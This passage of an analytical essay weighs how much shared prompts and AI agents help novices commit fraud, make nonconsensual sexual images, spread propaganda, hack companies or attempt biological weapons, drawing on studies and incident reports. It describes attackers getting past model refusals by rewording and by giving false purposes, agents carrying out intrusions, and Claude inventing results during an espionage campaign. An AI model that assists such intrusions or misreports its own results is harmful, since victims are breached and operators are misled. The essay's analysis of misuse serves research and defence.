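The evidence for this figure is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. The researchers had a model search participants' written notes for complaints about refusals. The suggested topics for those notes included unhelpful answers but not safeguards, so a participant who met a refusal but didn't mention it counted as having no difficulty. The percentages in this analysis are also multiples of 1/77, although the study had only 57 participants, which suggests that the analysis counted some people more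 than once.

When the researchers gave Long-Form Virology directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. A participant who met a refusal could switch to another model, as an attacker could. The study therefore suggests that mid-2025 safeguards were easy to avoid for questions like these, but it didn't test current ones.

### A study in which the public gained nothing

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found no such benefit for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to name the conditions that might be responsible and to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they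 would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action.

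The transcripts show that users often didn't know which details mattered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, well below their rate when working alone.

Users then chose poorly among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users' judgment added less than five percentage points. This is close to the result in the ten-answer example for someone who can't tell the answers apart.

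The two studies differ in ways that probably explain their opposite results. Most people know something about common symptoms and can easily look up more, while the novices in the biology study made little progress with a search engine. The biology participants could also paste a complete question into the model, whereas the medical participants had to describe the problem themselves. The medical participants received £2.25 each and used models from 2024, while the biology participants earned an hourly wage, used newer models, and could spend hours on a question.

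An attacker resembles both groups in some ways. Like the patients in the medical study, an attacker must work out what to ask and which details to include. But a determined attacker has plenty of time, may have a much stronger model, and may be working in a field where searching alone achieves little. The medical study is good evidence that a model's own score can greatly overstate what its users achieve, but its results probably understate how much a determined novice would gain.

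### Quick feedback and slow feedback

People can learn to distrust a bad source if something shows them it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. In the first four discussions, the model always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often the model persuaded participants in the fifth.

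Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion later trusted the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the reliable model persuaded people 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers describe the two as equally persuasive. The unreliable model's four wrong answers in a row apparently did not reduce these participants' trust.

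Feedback didn't protect everyone. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had been particularly unsure about, and a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants. They also couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading, which suggests that novices would have trouble spotting the deliberately false answers that some models give to harmful requests. But the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and had asked participants not to look anything up, so an ordinary chatbot mistake may be easier to catch.

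Outside an experiment, users aren't given the correct answers and have to learn from results. Jones and colleagues point out that this feedback may come late, depend on many other causes, or never come.

The time and money each attempt takes matter a great deal. If each answer has an independent 30% chance of being correct and the user can recognize success, finding one that works takes an average of about 3.3 attempts (1 / 0.3). That takes a few minutes if each attempt takes a minute, but more than three months and nearly $17,000 if each attempt takes a month and costs $5,000.

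Feedback can also be too ambiguous to use. Suppose a novice follows instructions that have a 30% chance of being correct, and fails. The chance that the instructions are correct falls to 2% if the novice can carry out correct instructions 95% of the time, but only to 26% if the novice can do so 20% of the time. In the second case, the novice still doesn't know whether to look for better instructions or practice the same ones.

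When a novice can tell within minutes, and with few resources, whether an answer worked, they can keep trying answers until one succeeds. Their chance of success then approaches the model's coverage, which was 97% in the ten-answer example. When feedback is slow, ambiguous or takes many resources to get, the novice can make only a few attempts or learns little from each, and the chance of success stays closer to the 30% accuracy of a single answer.

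## Fraud, sexual images and propaganda, where the output does the harm

A fraudulent email, a fake nude or a piece of propaganda is ready to use as soon as a model produces it. The person who asked for it has nothing to build and needs no expertise to judge the result, so most of the limits in the earlier sections barely apply. The last four of the five links each have a probability close to 1. With the invented values in the first section, this raises the success rate from 2% to nearly 50%, which is the chance that the copied prompt works.

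A short prompt lifetime also protects people less in these cases. Someone who makes one message a minute for eight hours a day can produce 3,360 in a week, and can send one good message to any number of people. The developer can then block the prompt but can't recall the text and images that users have already saved.

### How requests to undress people spread on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X in early 2026. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that users began asking for pictures of real women and children with their clothes removed in late December 2025. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had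 made of him in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

The Times used one model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to identify the sexual ones, then checked some of the results by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified 65% as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the center's overall estimate at about 3 million sexualized images out of 4.6 million.

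The center's estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. The center also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so some of the 3 million images may show people who agreed to them or who don't exist. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the center estimated that there were more than 23,000 overall. Given sampling error alone, that total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

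The Guardian reported on a doctoral researcher's sample of roughly 500 posts, nearly three quarters of which requested nonconsensual images of real women or minors. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them, about four in five of whom appeared to be women. It also found illegal Nazi and Islamic State material, so Grok's weak safeguards also helped people who wanted to make propaganda.

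The diffusion argument is mainly about how many people gain an ability, but these estimates count images. They don't show whether a few thousand people made hundreds each or a much larger number made one or two.

### An example to copy instead of a jailbreak

Most users apparently didn't need a jailbreak. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes short, plain requests that worked as written. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, likewise writes that a few words and a picture were enough. She argues that the safeguards were deliberately removed or left out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

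People did copy each other, though. When someone asks for an image in public and gets it, everyone who sees the exchange learns that the request works and how to phrase it. The Guardian reported that users also coached one another on prompts. This is the same process as in the diffusion argument, except that the copied wording had hardly any barrier to get past.

Musk's post probably attracted many of these users, but it is hard to say how many, because X had recently introduced the editing feature and some of the increase would presumably have happened without him. The episode is good evidence that huge numbers of people will make a harmful request when it takes no skill. We can infer little from it about how far a real jailbreak would spread, because a jailbreak has to keep working while a developer tries to block it.

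A developer could also have recognized many of these requests. Someone who asks a model to undress the person in a photograph states the purpose openly, so the model could refuse the request or a classifier could flag it.

### What X changed and what regulators did

On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. Paying takes no more skill than pasting text, but a fee deters casual users and a payment record makes it harder to stay anonymous. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also announced location-based blocking in countries where such images are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

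The new rules left gaps. Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Other tools were also available, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images on X goes much further than Grok.

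Several governments opened investigations, and some countries banned Grok. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and began a formal investigation a week later. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law lets Ofcom examine how X handles illegal images on its network, but doesn't let Ofcom investigate the separate Grok service for producing them.

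Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October. By then Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and had announced no findings on them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

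The European Commission opened its own investigation in January. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect.

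X introduced its first restriction only eight days after Musk's post, but users had already made millions of images. The official investigations have taken most of a year. They may change how companies design the next product, but they came too late to limit the first wave of copying.

### How often people click on AI-written fraud

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone trustworthy to get the recipient to open a link or reveal information. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person. Researchers can test both by sending harmless imitations to volunteers and counting how many click the link.

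*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, an early experiment, compared phishing emails written by GPT-4 with ones that people wrote using an established method. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with 101 participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The team included Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who made the pistol comparison. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked.

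| Experiment | Ordinary phishing | AI alone | Human method or experts | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |

In 2023 the model did worse than the human method, but a year later a newer system matched human experts. That match is less certain than the equal click rates of 54% make it look, because the groups were small. If the 101 participants were divided evenly, each group had about 25 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The advantage over ordinary phishing, which had a click rate of 12%, is too large to be plausibly due to chance. That 12% is also typical, since *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites rates of about 9% to 20% in controlled simulations.

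Both experiments are old compared with current models, but two newer studies asked people for their opinions instead of counting clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails realistic and less suspicious than a set of existing phishing emails. The group that rated the AI emails also scored slightly lower on knowledge of phishing (0.51 against 0.58), which may explain part of the difference. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) gave a model four increasing amounts of information about the recipient's workplace and asked people whether they would open the link in the resulting messages. Participants knew that the messages were simulated phishing, and according to the paper, the results don't predict real clicks.

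None of these studies gave a novice a shared prompt. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that gathered information about each target and wrote a message to fit, whereas a copied prompt contains nothing about the recipient. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, weak personalization was a problem in seven of the ten most suspicious emails but only two of the ten least suspicious. So a novice who sends everyone the same AI-written message would probably get a click rate between the 12% for ordinary phishing and the 54% for Heiding's tool.

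Phishing with a low click rate can still be profitable if sending more messages costs almost nothing. Heiding and colleagues estimate from an economic model that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for campaigns with large audiences. Most of the attackers they consider would use software rather than a chat window.

### When an honest person would ask for the same text

Fraudsters often don't need a jailbreak either, because the text they want looks like ordinary business writing. Companies send payment reminders, delivery notices and requests to update account details every day. A prompt for such a message looks the same whether the user works for the company or is impersonating it. A model that refused to write any of these messages would mostly stop honest users.

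For this kind of fraud, a model can provide a lot of uplift while a shared prompt adds almost none. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of people click on a novice's own message, 20% click on one that a model wrote in response to an innocent request, and 22% click on one from a jailbroken model. The jailbreak adds only two of the 17 percentage points gained, so blocking it would leave the other 15 in place.

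A jailbreak helps more when the request reveals its purpose, as when someone openly asks for a complete fraud scheme. Even then, a user who knows which parts the scheme needs can often ask for the harmless-looking ones separately, without a jailbreak. A novice who doesn't know may benefit from the jailbreak, because the model then plans the scheme as well as writing the text.

### Models that persuade better than experts

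The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

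The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat, and the models moved it another 4.6 points. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

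The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The loss of accuracy that some jailbreaks cause may therefore not matter for propaganda.

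Another of the experiments measured behavior. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The sums were tiny, and the canvassers had to type, so they might do better in person.

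When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the earlier conversation with the model or a canvasser had no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

The study measures what models can do and doesn't test a novice with a shared prompt. The researchers chose the models, wrote instructions based on earlier research into persuasion, and paid people to talk to the models about ordinary politics and charity. Still, a novice could copy such instructions as easily as a jailbreak, and wouldn't have to be persuasive because the model conducts the conversation. The novice would mainly lack people willing to talk to the model.

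### Audiences, payment and arrest

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive model doesn't automatically reach anyone. Platforms check who is opening accounts, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. They also note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. If a propagandist's model talks to 200 people and moves each by 12.9 points, the total effect is 2,580 points. If a popular account moves 100,000 readers by a tenth of a point each, the total is 10,000, almost four times as large.

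A prompt can't supply that audience. It can produce thousands of posts, but few people will see them unless the attacker has followers, advertising money or accounts that the platform trusts. Grok was unusual because its account published each image on a large social network, so it distributed the images as well as making them.

A fraudster needs contact details for people worth deceiving, a way to receive their money and a way to avoid arrest. Software can help with the first, as the tool in Heiding and colleagues' experiment did when it researched its targets. A model can give advice about the other two, but the fraudster still has to get a working bank account, and whoever collects the money leaves a trail that investigators can follow.

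If receiving money is the bottleneck, better emails help less than their click rates suggest. Suppose a fraudster emails 1,000 people and one in ten of those who click sends a payment. A 12% click rate produces 12 payments, and a 54% rate produces 54. But if banks close the fraudster's accounts after 20 payments, the better email raises the number only from 12 to 20.

Experienced criminals may therefore gain more from AI-written messages than novices do. They already have lists of targets and ways to move money, and the model saves them the work of writing. A novice can try to buy these lists and services from other criminals, but runs the same risk of being cheated as when buying a jailbreak service.

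Of these three harms, sexual images require the least beyond the model's output. The person making them doesn't have to collect money, and Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that Grok users worked from ordinary photos posted online. They also don't need a large audience, because an image can do serious harm even if only the victim's classmates or colleagues see it. The threat of punishment may deter some people, but the British and European investigations of the Grok episode concern X's duties, not the individuals who made the requests. The model's refusal is often the last obstacle to this kind of harm.

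## Hacking, where the target system shows what worked

A fraudulent email is ready to send once the model has written it, but hacking a company takes many steps, each dependent on the ones before. An intruder has to find a way in, get passwords, move between machines and copy the data out. But unlike someone working with chemicals or living organisms, the intruder usually learns at once whether a step worked. For example, the target computer accepts or rejects a stolen password within seconds.

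Quick feedback makes a large difference over a long task. Suppose that an attack has eight steps and that each attempt at a step has an independent 30% chance of working. With one attempt per step, the chance of completing the attack is 0.3⁸, or about 7 in 100,000. With up to ten attempts per step, it is

(1 − 0.7¹⁰)⁸ ≈ 0.80

An agent can make these attempts by itself, so its user doesn't have to understand the error messages or even see them.

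The 80% is far too high for a well-defended target, where the tenth attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes an agent that tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked. Technical feedback can also be ambiguous. In another case from the study, an agent repeatedly attacked a server that seemed to crash each time. This looked like progress, but the attack never gave the agent control of the server.

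An intruder also can't learn everything they need to know from the target. A command can succeed and still set off an alarm that the intruder never sees. Error messages don't show whether anyone will buy the stolen data or whether the police can trace the sale.

### An amateur with two agents

The most detailed record of a novice hacking with agents comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which the malware research group OALABS published in June 2026. An attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the group and was using it to attack others. The friend copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. Because the attacker had put his agents on that server, the copy included his instructions, the tools the agents ran, and the models' written reasoning and refusals.

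OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions, so many that it had Claude write a program to sort them. The attacker mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Opus 4.5, and made limited use of OpenAI's Codex.

The attacker's prompts were vague. He often gave Claude a goal in a few words and let it work out the rest. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the prompts were also full of typos. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that Claude looked for services exposed to the internet, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected the data. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

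Claude flagged only nine policy violations and Codex one, which is less than one per 100 sessions. The attacker got past most of them by rewording the request and repeating a false claim about his purpose. The only refusal he never overcame, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, came when he wanted data from the accounts of a private individual and that person's family. Claude detected that this didn't fit the purpose he had claimed.

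Most of the refusals came late, when he asked how to make money from what he had stolen, but he eventually got a list of strategies and an estimate of what each company's data was worth. Talos saw similar timing when a person with little programming knowledge had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected increasingly as the purpose became clear, but it had already supplied the basic program.

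### What the agents left to him

The attacker was much worse at staying hidden than his agents were at breaking in. He asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education. Later, while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

He also seems to have earned nothing. The logs contain no confirmation that he sold the data, extorted a victim or stole any money, and BGR reports that an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed. He could have sold something later without mentioning it to the agents, so the logs are weaker evidence than a record of failed sales would be. But even with a list of ways to profit, a novice still has to find a buyer, negotiate and receive the money safely, and may not notice a mistake in any of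 these steps for weeks.

Of the five links from the first section, the agents mostly took over recognizing correct answers, because they could test their own work. They also completed many of the technical steps that a chatbot would have left to its user. The novice still had to make the judgments about concealment and profit.

Researchers can read an attacker's logs only if the attacker failed to protect them, so this case can't be used to estimate how many novices make such mistakes in concealment. The count of 14 companies may be too high because it relies partly on records that the agents wrote, and agents sometimes exaggerate their success. A large error is less likely, though, because OALABS could compare those records with the session logs and other files.

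### Why the case is weak evidence about shared prompts

A simple false claim was enough for the attacker, who could adjust it when a model objected, so he didn't need an elaborate jailbreak. A developer who had blocked every prompt posted on public forums would probably not have stopped him. The case is therefore good evidence that agents help novices, but it provides little evidence about how much a copied prompt adds. BGR reports that he may have used another AI to write some of his prompts, in which case he didn't need another person's skill even for the wording.

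Blocking this sort of claim is difficult because security professionals truthfully say the same about their work. OALABS argues against making models refuse more often, partly because models refused some of its own researchers' requests while they were building their program for reading the logs. The researchers would benefit from looser safeguards, but they also note that the attacker used models at least a generation old and could probably have done the same with a less restrictive model.

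A shared jailbreak might matter more on a hosted model with stronger safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers hacking from December 2025 to August 2026 and found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos models. That may be because the safeguards worked, attackers could manage with older models, or Anthropic missed some cases.

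Closing accounts would also have been less effective than usual, because the attacker was using a stolen copy of Claude Code. It belonged to a software developer whose server was compromised on February 2, 2026, and the attacker copied the whole installation two weeks later. He also kept archives of other stolen copies. If an AI company closes a stolen account, the legitimate owner loses access and the attacker can switch to another stolen account. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen access keys.

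### Three earlier cases

Three earlier reports describe attackers with very different levels of skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who sold ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes spying by a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reported break-ins at firewalls, which control traffic into and out of a network, in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026).

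| Case | Attacker's skill | What the model did | Where it fell short | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller | Apparently too low to write working ransomware alone | Helped develop, market and distribute several versions | The seller depended on it to keep the product working | Anthropic's investigation and a sales advertisement |
| State-linked spying | High, with ample resources | 80–90% of the tactical work | Exaggerated and invented results | Anthropic's view of how the group used Claude |
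| Firewall break-ins | Low to medium | Planned attacks and wrote tools and commands | Its plans often failed on well-maintained systems | The attacker's own files, left on an open server |

The ransomware seller charged $400 to $1,200 for a package. The author of such a program can easily check that it encrypts files by running it on a spare computer, but it is harder to find out in advance whether it will escape detection on a victim's machine. The sale matters for the diffusion argument because someone with little skill had used Claude to make a finished product, which other criminals could buy without needing a prompt or a model. However, buyers could already get ransomware elsewhere, so Claude may have made much more difference to the seller than to them.

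In the spying campaign, people chose about 30 targets and approved the most important decisions, while Claude carried out most of the steps between those decisions. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Many of these errors are easy to catch. Anyone can try a password, and the group's software made compromised systems send back a signal when an attack worked. But a person needs some background to notice that a supposedly secret document is already public.

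In November 2025, Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. This was a prediction, because the group behind the attack was professional and had built its own software to coordinate the agents. Ten months later, the company reported that publicly available software reproduced much of this structure. A novice who downloads it gets many of the professionals' methods without understanding them. This is close to what the diffusion argument predicts, except that people are sharing a program instead of a prompt.

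The attacker in Amazon's report broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker tried common passwords on devices whose owners had left the login page open to the internet and didn't require a second proof of identity. Amazon didn't see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves. At several organizations, the attacker then copied entire databases of login details and targeted the backups, which often precedes a ransomware attack.

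The attacker largely failed at anything harder. The model's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan. According to the attacker's notes, attempts repeatedly failed because owners had fixed the flaw, closed the relevant connection or used a different operating system. Amazon found that the attacker then moved on to easier targets.

This attacker got quick feedback but often couldn't use it. Knowing that a command failed doesn't help much if the attacker can't work out why. In the OALABS case, the agent ran the commands itself and could respond to the errors, which may be why an apparently less skilled person got so far. The two attackers chose different targets and used different tools, so the comparison is only suggestive.

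### Whether ready-made tools would have done the same

Novices could hack before they had language models. Free programs search the internet for exposed systems, try common passwords and exploit known flaws. An agent's uplift is only what it adds to these tools, and it may be small when the target is poorly secured. Talos describes an operation that secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker found 814 file-sharing programs that were open to intruders, most of them still using the default password, and had up to 582 computers working at once. He used AI to manage his servers, but the recovered conversations don't directly link AI to the tools he used for these break-ins.

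The best evidence on ordinary criminals comes from an academic paper, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which used a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of criminal forums and chat channels. The paper found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that AI had lowered the skill needed to start hacking. People with little skill found AI programming tools less useful than ready-made scripts. Those who benefited were mostly skilled already and used models for routine programming, much as they had previously used reference sheets and code copied from websites.

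The researchers also think people overstate how much jailbroken models help people learn to hack. Newcomers join these communities partly for company and status, which a chatbot can't provide, and they learn from other members. Most criminals who did use AI chose ordinary commercial products over tools made for crime. AI had the largest effects in areas that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

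Many would-be hackers can use a shared script that already works instead of a shared prompt. The script has an advantage because its author has tested it, whereas a model may write different and faulty code each time. Criminals also sell services such as access to hacked computers, so a novice with money can skip the technical work.

A novice using scripts has to choose the right one, set it up and interpret the result, and an agent can do all three. An agent can also write an attack for a known flaw before anyone has published a ready-made one. As an invented example, suppose a company takes 30 days to repair a newly announced flaw and a ready-made tool appears on day 20. A novice who relies on the tool has 10 days to use it. If an agent can write a working attack on the first day, the novice has 29 days. OALABS' attacker used Claude to write attacks on known flaws, so this advantage isn't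 purely theoretical.

Agents have also helped exploit previously undocumented flaws. The activist in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Claude to develop an attack on one in WordPress, a program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites, and a ready-made tool couldn't have provided it. Anthropic presents the activist as a low-level attacker whom AI made far more capable, but he built his own scanning software and a system for managing agents, so it is unclear how much of a novice he was.

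### How much the attacker's own skill matters

Talos and Anthropic draw nearly opposite conclusions about skill. Talos studied prompt logs that attackers had left behind and concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Novices produced malicious programs that worked to some extent but couldn't improve or repair them, while experts built highly effective ones. Anthropic stated in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

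In one case in the Talos study, an experienced bulk emailer who knew little about programming had a model build a system for sending tens of millions of messages. The system had constant faults, many caused by the model's earlier changes. When a report listed all 2,050 sent messages as delivered, he knew from experience that this was implausible and told the model to investigate. Someone new to bulk email might have believed the report.

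Another attacker was moderately skilled at break-ins but less skilled as a programmer. He used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The file names suggest that he collected data from 54 of the 9,180 targets on his list, or about 0.6%. Such a low rate would be useless to someone who wanted to get into one particular company, but it still produced victims for an attacker who didn't care which targets he hit. Automation can compensate for limited skill when there are enough badly maintained computers to choose from.

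Many of Anthropic's cases support a narrower claim than its headline. The attackers include spies linked to the Russian state and a group with two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. These people aren't novices, though AI may let a few of them do the work of a large team. The company's best evidence about skill comes from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They often gave the agent a general goal and let it work out the details, and they sometimes didn't understand the network they were attacking.

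Unlike OALABS' attacker, those affiliates already worked within a criminal business that knew how to pressure victims and sell data. In one case they stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it on a public website to force a payment. With the technical work largely automated, this kind of experience may matter more in determining which criminals succeed.

Talos and Anthropic may also have reached different conclusions because they looked at different attackers. Anthropic writes that it selected the most notable cases and that they aren't typical misuse, while Talos also included people who struggled. Neither measured how often novices succeed. Stronger models could also make skill matter less. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, which suggests that an agent may soon need even less direction, at least against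 a network that nobody is defending.

### Which attackers become visible

Published cases are a poor sample of what hackers do with AI. Reports rarely include novices who fail, which makes success look more common than it is. They also omit careful attackers who leave no logs, so they probably understate what competent people achieve. These biases work in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large they are, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

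The companies also have interests of their own. Anthropic uses its reports to advertise how capable its model is and how well it detects abuse, although it also includes embarrassing details that it could have left out. Amazon recommends several of its own security products in its report, and Cisco sells protection against the attacks that Talos studies. OALABS made neither of the models in its case and worked from complete session logs, so its account is unusually strong, but it concerns only one person.

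Selection may also explain why the sources disagree about safeguards. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, while Hughes and colleagues saw encouraging signs that they were limiting new kinds of harm. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, so the weak safeguards were largely those of commercial developers. But the Talos study drew on logs from people who kept using AI, and someone who gave up after a refusal would have left much less evidence. In one case, a model refused an attacker, who then switched to an unrestricted model and continued with considerable success.

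The forum evidence avoids some of these problems because it includes people who never carried out a successful attack. But Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out organized crime groups and governments, and they describe their results as early. Someone who can ask an agent for help also has less reason to ask a forum, so forum posts may increasingly leave out the people who rely on agents most. Developers could measure success rates better. They could follow a random sample of accounts that attempt a break-in, including those that give up, and compare the results with what similar people achieve using ready-made tools.

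## Biological and chemical weapons, where the work is physical

To make a biological or chemical weapon, someone has to get materials, work with them by hand and find out whether the result is what they intended. A copied prompt can supply advice about this work but can't do any of it. The limits on a novice are therefore stronger here than for fraud or hacking, since an agent can break into a network through the same connection it uses to receive instructions.

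### What a prompt can't supply

A supplier can refuse to sell to an attacker even if a chatbot has answered the attacker's questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026 by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, describes DNA manufacture as the point where a computer design becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers want. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on such orders. The checks have gaps. Chan and colleagues warn that they rely heavily on resemblance to known hazardous sequences, and that some laboratories can now make DNA on their own machines.

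The work also takes tacit knowledge. For example, a person who grows cells has to keep them free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Written instructions can describe healthy cells, but a beginner may still not notice that a batch is dying.

Feedback is slower than in hacking, and each attempt costs more. With ten tries per step, the agent in the earlier hacking example finished eight steps about 80% of the time. If an attempt takes weeks and uses up scarce materials, a person with the same 30% chance per attempt may get only two tries per step. The chance of finishing is then

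(1 − 0.7²)⁸ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. A failed attempt may not reveal its cause either, since a wrong instruction, a contaminated sample and a clumsy hand can all produce the same dead cells. The finished product is even harder to test without injuring its maker or attracting attention.

Even plentiful information may therefore not be enough. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model and generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. An attacker would still have had to make one of those molecules before using it as a weapon.

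### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much models help with physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people each worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

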